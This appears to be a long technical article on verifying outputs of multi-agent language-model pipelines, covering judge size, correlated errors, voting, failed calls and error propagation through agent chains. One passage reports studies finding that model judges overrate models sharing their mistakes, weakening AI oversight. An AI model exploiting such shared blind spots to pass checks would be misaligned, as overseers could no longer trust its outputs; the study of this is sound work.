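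Several features of the test may have favoured the small model. Pavlíček and colleagues developed the judge's prompt using that model, ran all the models in compressed form and switched off their step-by-step reasoning. The largest model had about 33 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how a frontier model would perform as a verifier. The sample also had equal numbers of supported and refuted claims, whereas about three fifths of the claims in AVeriTeC are refuted. The two Qwen judges were almost equal on refuted claims (74 and 73 right out of 105), so the gap would probably be smaller on AVeriTeC's usual mix. Still, the experiment shows that a larger verifier doesn't always give more correct verdicts, even when it has all the evidence.

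### The role that determined the outcome

Pavlíček and colleagues tried six assignments of models to the Tribunal's roles. The Tribunal reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims when they changed the proposers but kept the auditor, and on 72% to 75% when they changed the auditor's size but kept the proposers. Using Nemotron, by far the weakest judge, as one of the proposers did no visible harm.

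The Tribunal therefore behaved much like its auditor working as a judge. With the same 9B proposers, the 27B auditor let through 68 supporting findings and the 9B auditor let through 106. The researchers had predicted that a large auditor with small proposers would produce more reliable verdicts than a small auditor with large proposers, but 79% of the first setup's decided verdicts were correct, compared with 81% of the second's. They recommend choosing an auditor by how well it judges similar evidence rather than by its size.

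This seems to conflict with the Stanford experiments on summaries, in which enlarging the small reader helped far more than enlarging the large model. But the Tribunal's auditor had the full packet as well as the proposers' quotations, so it could still see most of what a weak proposer left out. A verifier that sees only its subagents' reports depends more on them.

### Deciding without the evidence

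In a second test, the researchers removed the annotators' answers and left only passages written for other claims, so the right response was usually to leave the claim undecided. The 9B judge still gave a decided verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B judge on 21. The Tribunal, with 9B proposers, did so on 38 claims with the 9B auditor and 25 with the 27B auditor.

One of these claims was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The packet included an answer about an unrelated story, which said that the story came from "a prank website called React 365". Both proposers quoted it as refuting the claim, the 9B auditor agreed, and the Tribunal returned "refuted". The quotation was genuine, so the program's check passed it. (Between 63% and 81% of the decided verdicts in this test matched the annotators' label. Some of the leftover passages were probably relevant, and the models may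 have remembered some answers, so these verdicts are not all errors.)

The 27B judge seems safer here, but it was also less willing to decide when it had the evidence. A comparison of odds separates caution from skill. The 9B judge decided on 203 claims and left 97 with the full packet, and decided on 43 and left 257 without the evidence. Its odds of deciding were

(203 ÷ 97) ÷ (43 ÷ 257) = 12.5

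times as high with the evidence as without. For the 27B judge the ratio is 12.6. By this rough measure, the larger model was no better at recognising whether it had the evidence. It only required more before deciding. A prompt or a confidence threshold might have made the smaller model equally cautious for much less computation.

### Measuring shared errors

Agreement between models is only useful if they tend to be wrong on different claims. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, because two accurate models agree most of the time simply by being right. Pavlíček and colleagues use error consistency, which corrects for accuracy:

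κ = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of claims on which both models are right or both are wrong. "Expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent, which is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) for models with accuracies p and q. κ is 0 if the errors coincide no more often than the accuracies predict, and 1 if both models are wrong on exactly the same claims.

The 27B Qwen judge and the Gemma judge were each right on slightly more than half of the claims, so the expected share is about 0.50. The published counts imply that they were both right or both wrong on about 89% of claims. This gives

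κ = (0.89 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.78

These models come from different companies, but their errors were the most similar of any pair in the study. The two Qwen judges of different sizes had a κ of 0.52. The 9B judge and the vote of five had a κ of 0.83, as expected when the same model rereads the same passages.

The 27B Qwen judge and Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The 27B judge gave only 28 wrong verdicts other than "not enough evidence", so both models answered "not enough evidence" in at least 87 of the 115 cases. This shared caution is less dangerous than two models agreeing on a false claim, but it still makes the second opinion less useful.

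Pavlíček and colleagues had expected an auditor from another model family to share fewer errors with the judge. When the Tribunal decided claims that the 27B judge had got wrong, it also got 32 of 59 wrong with the Gemma auditor and 24 of 52 wrong with the 27B Qwen auditor. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the prediction. The largest gain from replacing a judge's verdicts, ten points, came from the version whose errors were least like the judge's (κ = 0.34), which combined 27B proposers with a 9B auditor. But this only raised the 27B judge to 186 correct verdicts, the same number the 9B judge reached alone.

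### Similar mistakes across many models

Larger studies also find that models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two of the 71 models on the first leaderboard both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Among the 349 models on the second, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

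Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after accounting for shared company and architecture. Mistakes in the answer keys might explain part of this, since good models would agree on right answers that were marked wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, using a measure that extends κ.

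Both studies found that shared mistakes bias models that judge other models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for marking the others. The judge overestimated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. A verifier that checks a report against its own memory has the same weakness. If the verifier and the subagent both learned the $448 million figure from the original press release, the verifier's memory will confirm the error.

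In both studies, however, the models answered the same questions independently. Neither study tested a verifier reading another model's report, so the percentages can't be used directly to estimate how often a pipeline will fail.

### Nine votes with a common cause

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates how much shared errors weaken a vote in which nine workers each judge whether a claim is true. The votes are synthetic, with no language model involved, so every result follows from assumed error rates.

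Suppose each worker is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if at least five are wrong, and the probability of this is

Σ C(9,k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁹⁻ᵏ for k = 5 to 9, which is 1.96%

C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose which k workers are wrong. Now suppose that a shared failure occurs in 10% of cases, for example because all nine receive the same outdated table, and that each worker is then wrong 80% of the time. In those cases the majority is wrong 98.04% of the time. Overall, its error rate is

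0.9 × 1.96% + 0.1 × 98.04% = 11.57%

Comparing 1.96% with 11.57% slightly overstates the effect of sharing, because the shared failures also raise each worker's error rate from 20% to 26%. The majority of nine independent workers with a 26% error rate would be wrong 5.7% of the time, so the shared cause roughly doubles the error. Adding workers would barely help, because even an unlimited number would be wrong in almost all the shared failures, leaving an error rate of about 10%.

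A modest overlap is enough to produce this result. In the model, κ between any two workers is 0.17, which is below the lowest κ for any pair of the four judges in the fixed-evidence study (0.28).

Errors also increase when the verifier receives only group majorities instead of all the votes. Suppose three lead models each collect three votes on the revenue claim and pass on only their group's majority. If the groups cast two, two and zero votes for "true", two of the three leads report "true", although the individual votes are five to four for "false". Passing on only group majorities raises the error rate from 1.96% to 3.02% with independent errors, and from 11.57% to 12.42% with shared failures. If each lead passes on its vote count, the verifier recovers the overall majority.

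### When to check a unanimous vote

Krishnamaneni and Kurni show that when the verifier can check only some of the votes, checking the closest ones can be the wrong choice. This strategy is similar to sending only low-confidence answers to a larger model. The table gives the chance that the majority is wrong for each split of the nine votes, calculated from the model's formulas. Each column uses a different per-worker error rate during a shared failure.

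| Split of votes | Majority wrong, if workers err 80% of the time in a shared failure | Majority wrong, if workers err 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

In the first column, close votes are the least reliable and deserve checking first. In the second, a shared failure often misleads all the workers into the same wrong vote. Unanimity is suspicious there because independent workers who are each right 80% of the time would agree unanimously in only 13% of cases. With the other settings unchanged, the order of reliability reverses when the error rate in a shared failure is about 88%.

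When the error rate in shared failures is 90% and 24% of cases are checked, checking the cases with the closest votes reduces the overall error from 11.75% to 9.98%. Checking the same number at random reduces it to 9.41%. Checking the cases where a check helps most, starting with the unanimous ones, reduces it to 6.73%.

The missed footnote is probably closer to the second column. Subagents that read only the main table will nearly all report $448 million, so their agreement is no evidence about the note. By contrast, a vote on whether the Ohio plant was the "main" cause is likely to be close because the question is hard, and close votes like that may deserve attention.

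These calculations assume that the verifier is wrong 2% of the time, even during a shared failure. This is plausible if the verifier opens the sources and reads beyond the table. If it reads only the subagents' reports, it may be wrong in every shared failure. Checking every case would then give an error rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.8%, slightly worse than the unchecked vote's 11.57% in the first scenario. A stronger verifier can reduce the first term, which is already small, but it needs evidence beyond the subagents' reports to reduce the second.

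### Failed calls counted as rejections

A pipeline can also lose information after the subagents finish. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) built a system that searched for a proof of an open problem in coding theory. Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) all had to approve a proof. The program recorded the same "not approved" whether a model found a mathematical error, a call failed, or a call returned an unreadable answer.

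Twelve attempted proofs reached this stage. For ten of them, the Claude call produced no usable answer, so the proof could not be approved whatever the other two models found. The system never reported a fault, and the outcome looked as if all three models had rejected the proof on its merits. The system probably didn't reject a correct proof in these runs, since the problem is still open, but the same failure would have caused it to reject one.

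The all-parts rule for subclaims creates the same risk. If a claim has four subclaims, each subagent call fails independently 2% of the time, and the program stores a failed call as "not supported", then 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8% of true claims are rejected only because a call failed.

The failure rate varies widely between systems. In the fixed-evidence study, 25 of 4,500 outcomes failed (about 0.6%). In earlier tests by Pavlíček and colleagues, where the Tribunal searched web pages, 8 to 11% of hearings failed. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a system of cooperating models, running on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On two of three benchmarks, more than half of its incorrect outputs were format errors, in which the system gave no final answer because a model had not followed the required format.

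The program should store "rejected", "abstained" and "failed" as different values, repeat a failed call, and report a fault if the failure persists. Repeating a call is much less useful when the input itself is wrong. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted faults in chains of arithmetic steps. When a tool failed, the model did the calculation by hand and reached the right result in all 30 runs, but it never reached the right result when an earlier value was corrupted, and retrying reproduced the error. The test largely guaranteed this result by leaving the corrupted value in place during the retries, but a subagent that receives the same outdated table twice faces the same problem.

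Counting failures as rejections at least prevents an unread proof from passing. Xu and colleagues also found it useful to require more than one approval, because Gemini approved three attempts that claimed to solve the open problem and GPT-5.4 rejected all three. But no expert reviewed those attempts, and the researchers did not test whether asking the same model twice would have worked as well.

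### Correct answers lost in a vote

A vote can also discard a correct answer that one of the models found. *OrchestraBench* cites a system in which at least one model was right on 95.5% of questions, but the final answer was right on only 87.4%. The paper describes the difference as correct answers that orchestration throws away, which might suggest that a lead model read the answers and chose badly.

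In the original experiment, *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 worked without a lead model. They answered graduate-level science questions, read each other's answers and voted on the best one. The winner then wrote the final answer. The system still did slightly better than its best single member, which scored 85.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

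The percentages are consistent with a test of 198 questions. For 189 of them, at least one model was right, but the system was right on only 173, so the vote rejected 16 correct answers. In 11 of those 16 cases, only one of the four models was right. One question was about how many of six stars a telescope's instrument could detect. Only Claude Sonnet 4 accounted for the brightest star overloading the detector, and the system chose the other models' answer.

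Most of the eight-point gap therefore comes from questions that only one model answered correctly, and no majority rule could recover those answers. Some were probably lucky guesses, since if four models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 68% of the time. The share of questions that at least one model gets right is therefore an upper limit that a real verifier is unlikely to reach.

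*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on questions about Colombian law, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, which explains why the vote did worse than the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but this is less informative because 15 random guessers would reach 98.7% if each question had four options.

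A fact-checker should give a lone dissenting report more attention than a vote would. If eight subagents report $448 million and one reports $436 million from note 7, the verifier should open note 7 instead of counting votes. It should also collect all the reports before any subagent sees the others. When Tian and colleagues let the models see the votes already cast, the answer with the first vote won 67.8% of the time, up from 54.1% when the votes were hidden.

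### Checks that would expose a false claim

Agreement among subagents is weak evidence for a claim if they would have agreed even if it were false. Passing a check is stronger evidence if the check has a known chance of failing when the claim is false. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a series of such checks justifies accepting a claim. In one of their examples, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule must satisfy J requirements and a person checks one at random, a faulty schedule fails the check with probability at least 1/J, however persuasively the model defends it.

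Many model-based checks have no such guarantee. Zhang and colleagues also simulated a simpler arrangement in which a second model verified answers to two sets of difficult questions. For some pairs of models, the answers the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest, but for other pairs they were not.

Opening random chunks of a long document is rarely an efficient way to check a single claim. If the restatement is in one of 20 chunks of an annual report, opening three at random finds it 15% of the time. If the main table refers to "note 7", following that reference works much better.

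Random checks are more useful for measuring the pipeline as a whole. Krishnamaneni and Kurni suggest sampling cases with different vote margins and comparing both the majority vote and the verifier's verdict with trusted labels. Suppose a person checks 100 randomly chosen accepted claims against the full sources and finds that eight are false. Then probably 4% to 15% of all the claims the pipeline accepts are false. If the subagents unanimously supported many of the eight, the developer should devote a larger share of the checks to unanimous votes.

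## How an error becomes harder to detect as it is passed on

A wrong figure is easiest to check while it is still stated as a number. Anyone with the annual report can compare "2025 revenue was $448 million" with note 7, which gives $436 million. Once other models have used the number in a calculation and described the result in words, a checker has to work out which number the description is based on before looking it up.

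### From a number to a conclusion

Suppose the revenue figure passes through four models, each of which sees only the text from the model before it:

| Form | Text | What a checker needs to find the error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw number | "2025 revenue was $448 million" | Note 7 |
| Derived percentage | "Revenue grew 12%" | Revenue for both years, and note 7 |
| Narrative sentence | "Growth was strong after the Ohio plant opened" | The percentage behind "strong", revenue for both years, and note 7 |
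| Approved conclusion | "The analysis is consistent" | All of the above, and a reason to doubt the approval |

The percentage contains less information than the figures it was calculated from. A rise from $400 million to $448 million is 12%, but so is a rise from $50 million to $56 million. By the data processing inequality, no later model can recover the original figures from the percentage alone.

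The narrative sentence replaces the percentage with an adjective. Growth based on the restated figure was 9%, which many writers would also call strong, so the sentence may be true even though its basis is wrong. The sentence also implies that the plant caused the growth, which neither revenue figure supports. A reviewer who sees only this sentence finds nothing inconsistent in it.

Warnings can disappear in the same way when a model derives one figure from another. In an experiment in *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), a tool labelled a page number as an estimate, but the agents sometimes treated a second page number derived from it as definite.

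### Planted errors in a four-agent chain

Singh and Pawar (2026) tried to measure this effect in *The Hallucination Snowball*. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement a model presents as fact. Their chain has a Researcher that extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst that calculates changes and ratios, a Writer that turns these into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a Reviewer that checks the prose for consistency. Only the Researcher sees the filings.

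In the paper's example, Boeing's costs are given as $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates a rise of 8.3% from the wrong figure, the Writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the Reviewer approves the result. A rise of 8.3% implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before. If that earlier figure was right, costs actually fell by about 4%.

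Singh and Pawar used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a question set about company filings that also appeared in the Minions tests. After the Researcher finished, a program altered two or three numbers per question, 346 in total. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15 to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

Two detectors then checked each agent's text. One was GPT-4o, acting as an auditor. It didn't have the filings, so it could only check whether the text was plausible and consistent. The other was a program that compared numbers in the text with the benchmark's answers and evidence passages, and with the Researcher's original text.

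| Text examined | Model judge | Program with reference values | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline happened before the text reached the Reviewer, which mainly edited it. In the final text, 82 of the errors (23.7%) triggered neither detector, and Singh and Pawar say these survived undetected.

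Some of the undetected errors may have been left out of the final report. In a later run without any checks, only 60.7% of the altered numbers were still in the final report, because the agents had omitted the rest. The detection rates appear to count all 346 errors at every stage, so a number that the Writer omitted would count as undetected. If the first experiment's reports omitted the same share, the judge's 50.9% detection rate would mean that it caught 84% of the errors that remained, compared with 74% at the Researcher stage.

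This calculation is rough because a different model wrote the later reports and the judge could still flag a percentage after the number it was based on was gone. Still, it means the fall from 72.0% to 50.9% doesn't show that each remaining error became harder to detect.

The evidence is better for the step from raw numbers to calculations. The judge's detection rate fell by 11.6 points there, but only 4.6% of the altered numbers disappeared at that step in the later run. This supports the idea that derived figures are harder to check than raw ones. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate for the judge, so it is unclear how many correct figures it flagged.

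### Stronger judges without the filing

Singh and Pawar then tested whether better models would catch more errors. They gave the models the Researcher's text, where the errors were still raw numbers. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters caught 51.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5% and DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7%. The strongest model tested, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, caught 87.0%.

Singh and Pawar call this a structural ceiling. Five models are too few to establish where a ceiling lies, but the pattern of misses supports part of the argument. The Qwen model caught 98.0% of the altered percentages and 85.6% of the altered dollar amounts. A wrong percentage can look implausible by itself, but a company's costs could plausibly be a fifth higher or lower. A stronger model may know more companies' figures, but it still needs the filing to check the rest.

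They also estimate that the Qwen model would catch only 60 to 65% of the errors in the final report. This estimate assumes the same decline they measured with GPT-4o; they did not test the Qwen model on the later texts.

The altered numbers were also further from the correct values than many real errors are. For example, the revenue figure of $448 million is only 2.8% above the restated $436 million.

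### Gates at the handoffs

In the third experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash played all four agents under three conditions. The first had no check. The second had a check on the final report that could flag wrong numbers but not change them. The third had a check at each of the three handoffs that flagged wrong numbers and told the next agent to use the correct ones. Both kinds of check were programs that compared numbers with reference values, allowing a 2% difference.

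| Measure | No check | Final check | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered numbers still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of the planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a pipeline's checks matters more than whether it checks. To explain this result, they model an error as moving through four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible. The model is a first-order Markov process, so the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current one.

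At each handoff, the error escapes the gate with some probability s. They take these probabilities from the gates' detection rates of 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7%, so the first is 1 − 0.754 = 0.246. The chance of escaping all three gates is then

P = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The measured survival was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to the gates failing to match numbers that agents had rounded or written in another format.

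A larger problem is that multiplying the probabilities only works if s₂ is the chance that the second gate misses an error the first gate also missed. But the published intervals have the width expected if each rate is a share of all 346 errors, including those an earlier gate had already caught.

The first gate caught 261 errors and missed 85. According to the formula, the later gates should have caught about 57% of those 85, or 48 errors. But all three gates together caught 266, so the later ones found only five that the first had missed. This kind of gate couldn't recognise most of the errors that escaped the first one.

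Eighty errors, or 23.1%, therefore passed every gate, more than twice what the formula predicts. Only 56 reached the final report, probably because agents also left out some wrong numbers by chance. If 60.7% of the 80 had remained, as in the run without checks, about 49 would have reached it.

### Whether timing made the difference

The gates and the final check differed in both when they ran and whether they could correct errors. The gates could pass a correction to the next agent, but the final check left the report unchanged. It therefore couldn't reduce the number of errors in the report, so the 2.3-point difference (eight errors) between no check and a final check must be variation between runs.

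Singh and Pawar didn't run a fair test of timing, which would let the final check send the report back to the Writer with the correct values. Such a check could catch many errors, since in the first experiment the program with reference values still flagged 67.1% of the errors in the final text. It might still do worse than early gates, because the Writer would have to fix a calculation and an explanation as well as a number.

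The low detection rate of the third gate doesn't show that prose hides errors either. That gate read text from which most of the wrong numbers had already gone:

| Gate | Errors caught, of all 346 | Wrong numbers still in the text it read | Caught, as a share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the Researcher | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% |
| After the Analyst | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% |
| After the Writer | 10.7% | 24.6% | 43% |

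The last column rests on the assumption that a gate flags only numbers that are still present. On that basis, the second gate was almost as effective as the first. The third was less effective, but by then a high proportion of the remaining errors were ones the earlier gates had been unable to match.

Singh and Pawar advise developers to invest in the first gate because it caught nearly every error that any gate caught. But catching an error didn't always remove it. The first gate flagged 75.4% of the wrong numbers, yet 70.2% were still in the Analyst's text afterwards. The share fell to 24.6% only after the second gate repeated the corrections. Some of the remaining numbers may be ones the Analyst quoted while correcting them. There was no run with the first gate alone, so it's unclear how much the later gates contributed.

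Even so, the experiment shows that gates remove most large numerical errors before the final report when a program has the correct values and can pass them on. The number of reports free of planted errors rose from 26 to 96 out of 140. The gates made no model calls, added about 0.9 seconds per run, and rejected a correct value once in 266 interventions.

A fact-checker rarely has the correct values in advance, because its task is to find them. If the gate takes its reference value from the main table of the annual report, it will approve $448 million. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit on how well gates can perform than to an estimate of what a developer would get.

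The measure of survival also misses part of the original problem because it only checks for the altered number. If the final report omits the $448 million but keeps "strong growth after the plant opened", the error counts as gone.

### Caught errors that left gaps

In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught an error, the wrong number disappeared but the correct one never replaced it. The gate had attached the correction as a note, which the next agent did not use. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value directly in the agent's context.

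They blame these gaps for most of the drop in quality scores, from 4.44 with a final check to 3.93 with gates. A model assigned the scores by judging internal consistency without seeing the filings, so a coherent report with a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap. The scores also vary by chance. The run with a final check scored 0.28 higher than the run without one, although the check couldn't alter the report. Compared with no check, the gates lowered the score by only 0.23.

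Removing a figure without replacing it could still produce a wrong verdict. If a gate removes $448 million and the verifier never receives $436 million, the verifier may answer "not enough evidence" when the filing refutes the claim. The report should therefore include both the replacement figure and the reason for the removal.

Instructions from a gate may also weaken as later agents restate them. For example, "Do not use $448 million" could become "some figures may have been restated". *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested restrictions that one agent had to pass to the next. No restrictions were lost when the next agent received them directly, but a model auditor found losses in 28.3% of 120 cases when the handoff first restated them in terms of a deadline.

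### A chain in which the error score fell

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found what looks like the opposite result. Their error score (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third. In chains of two agents, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. They ran chains of each length 250 times.

The two experiments differ in almost everything except that models work one after another:

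| | Singh and Pawar | Jamshidi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Company filings | Ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire |
| What later agents receive | Only the previous agent's text | The original prompt and all earlier answers |
| Their task | Calculate, write prose, check consistency | Revise the answer |
| Errors | Numbers altered by a program | Whatever the models got wrong |
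| Measure | Whether a detector flags each error, or the number remains | Average error score over all claims in an answer |

A later agent in the second study could correct a mistake about photosynthesis from its own knowledge, but an Analyst usually can't correct an altered cost figure without the filing. The later agents in that study also had the original prompt and a task that allowed them to correct errors.

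Some of the improvement came from the order of the models. Judging by the paper's averages, GPT-5.3 was always first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third in the main runs. GPT-5.3's average score of 0.418 equals the average first-agent score, and Llama 3's 0.272 equals the final score. The main runs therefore can't separate the effect of revising from the effect of ending with a model that scores better on this measure.

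Jamshidi and colleagues also tried all six orders of the three models. Chains ending with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, those ending with DeepSeek 0.286 and 0.304, and those ending with GPT-5.3 0.326 and 0.338. The chains ending with GPT-5.3 scored well below the model's average of 0.418 as the first agent in the main runs, which suggests that seeing earlier answers helped it. They don't report Llama's score as the first agent, so a chain that began with Llama could have made its answer worse.

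The error score combines a language model's judgment with a measure of how closely each claim resembles a reference fact, so it also isn't the share of false claims. "Revenue was $448 million" and "revenue was $436 million" are very similar sentences, so the similarity measure would probably barely detect the kind of error that Singh and Pawar planted.

A separate measure of factual accuracy fell slightly along the chain, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because agents sometimes removed material instead of correcting it. When the researchers matched claims between successive answers, they classed 35.2% as corrected, 19.4% as weakened, 21.3% as errors that persisted, 11.4% as deleted and 7.3% as worse. Another 3.8% were "overcorrected", meaning that the next agent had distorted or removed something true.

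The two studies largely agree that errors become rarer as text is passed on. The altered numbers in the filings did so without any checks, falling from 96.8% in the Researcher's text to 60.7% in the final report. An error can disappear because a model corrects it or leaves it out, and both happened in both studies. Singh and Pawar's main claim is about how easily a checker can find the errors. Jamshidi and colleagues did not measure this. They describe a design with planted errors and chains of five and seven agents, which would have allowed a closer comparison, but report no separate results for them.

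Fact-checking can resemble either study, depending on the claim. A later model may recognise a mistake about photosynthesis, but for the restated revenue of an obscure company, it relies on what the earlier models passed on.

### Copying and repeated rewriting

Information can pass through several models with little loss. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) gave models short notes containing twelve invented facts and had them pass on the complete note six times. With a strong commercial model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every format tested. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, between 61.2% and 81.7% survived, depending on the format.

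Zeng concludes that severe loss requires either a weak model or stages that transform the content. The stages in the Snowball chain do transform the content, since its agents calculate and write prose instead of copying.

Accurate copying also preserves mistakes. Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one halfway through some of the weak model's chains. After three more handoffs, 83 to 100% of those chains still contained the wrong name. Nothing else in the note contradicted the name, so the model had no way to correct it. The error did not noticeably spread to the other facts.

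The small model did best with plain text and an instruction to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. This format preserved 96.2% of the facts at the first handoff, compared with 80.0% for a fixed record with named fields. The record lost much less at later handoffs, but plain text with the instruction still preserved more facts after six handoffs. The instruction may therefore be the better choice for a subagent that reports directly to the verifier.

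Looser instructions cause larger losses. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash pass on the "important parts" of a 195-word news article 100 times. On average, 8.8 of 26 marked details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names and places lasted longest, while percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt disappeared quickly. Yet people rated text from such chains as more credible than the originals, and they remembered fewer facts from it. In the revenue example, the company's name would probably outlast the words "before restatement".

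Repeated translation can change the facts in a story. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models with 7 to 9 billion parameters translate short texts into other languages and back, up to 100 times. One article reported that a lorry driver had been fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a car. After ten rounds through Thai, the text reported that a bus had been fined. After 100 rounds, it reported that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation following an explosion.

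Translating through French gave much better results than translating through Thai. With four intermediate languages in each round, the original supported only about 5% of the facts after ten rounds. Less random word choice and stricter instructions both reduced the damage. A hundred translations is far more than any fact-checker would use, so the study mainly shows which conditions make errors accumulate.

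Stronger models still make such errors when editing. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models documents from 52 fields and asked for a series of changes, each followed by a request to reverse it, so a perfect model would return the original. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost or altered about 25% of the content on average. GPT-4o, a much older model, kept only 14.7%. Almost all the models handled Python code without loss, so the average is a poor guide to how much a particular kind of document will lose.

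About 80% of the damage occurred in a few rounds that each lowered the score by at least ten points, while other rounds were nearly perfect. By the twentieth edit, 55.2% of GPT-5.4's runs had had at least one such round. A developer who inspects only the first handoff could therefore find nothing wrong in a chain that later badly damages the document.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest models more often altered it, which is harder for a verifier to notice.

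## Why repeated rounds of checking can lower accuracy

The models in a chain only pass text forward, but a verifier can query its subagents again. Suppose it has correctly refuted the revenue claim because of note 7. If it runs another check and the next subagent reports $448 million from the main table, the verifier may change its correct verdict to a wrong one. Another round raises accuracy only if it corrects more verdicts than it makes wrong.

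### Accumulation and compounding

Errors accumulate if each round can introduce a new error regardless of earlier ones. For example, a subagent might misread the plant's opening date in round two, a mistake unrelated to the revenue figure. Errors compound if an error that the verifier has accepted makes the next one more likely. This would happen if the verifier accepted in round one that revenue grew by 12%, when it really grew by 9%, and then prompted the subagents to explain the 12% rise. They would look for causes big enough to account for 12%, and might exaggerate the plant's role.

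Suppose each of five rounds has a 4% chance of a new error. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.96⁵ = 18.5%, and the average number of errors is 5 × 0.04 = 0.20. Suppose instead that the chance rises to 20% in every round after the first error. The chance of at least one error is still 18.5%, because the rise comes only after an error, and the average number increases only to 0.26. But if the first error comes in round one, the other four rounds add 0.8 errors on average, compared with 0.16 if the chance had stayed at 4%.

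Counting the runs that contain an error can't show whether errors compound. Comparing runs with and without an early error isn't enough either, because a difficult claim causes more errors in every round. A better test is to plant an error in one of two otherwise identical runs and see whether more errors follow in that run than in the other.

### A model of one more round

A simple model shows when another round helps. Let a be the share of verdicts that are right, b the chance that a round spoils a right verdict, and c the chance that it repairs a wrong one. After the round, the right verdicts are those that survived and those that the round repaired:

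a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

Accuracy stops changing when the losses equal the repairs, so that ab = (1 − a)c. Solving for a gives the limit:

L = c ÷ (b + c)

If b + c is less than 1, each round multiplies the gap between accuracy and the limit L by 1 − b − c. After t rounds, accuracy is L + (1 − b − c)ᵗ × (a₀ − L), where a₀ is the starting accuracy. The table starts at 85% accuracy and uses c = 0.20 in both columns.

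| Extra rounds | Accuracy if b = 0.08 | Accuracy if b = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 1 | 81.2% | 86.3% |
| 2 | 78.5% | 87.3% |
| 5 | 74.1% | 89.2% |
| 10 | 71.9% | 90.4% |
| Limit | 71.4% | 90.9% |

Accuracy falls in the middle column even though a round is two and a half times as likely to repair a wrong verdict as to spoil a right one. Out of 100 verdicts, 85 are right and 15 are wrong, so the first extra round spoils 6.8 and repairs only 3. At 85% accuracy, a round helps only if the repair rate c is more than 85/15 = 5.7 times the spoiling rate b. At 50% accuracy, c only has to be larger than b, so a round with the same rates can help a weak system and harm a strong one.

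The model treats b and c as constant, but they can change even if the checking procedure stays the same. Suppose half of the wrong verdicts have a 40% chance of repair in each round and the other half have none. In the first round, c is 20%. If there are 15 wrong verdicts at the start, an average of 12 remain after that round, of which 4.5 are repairable and 7.5 are not, so c falls to 15% in the next round. A wrong verdict caused by a missed footnote is unrepairable if every round uses the same table.

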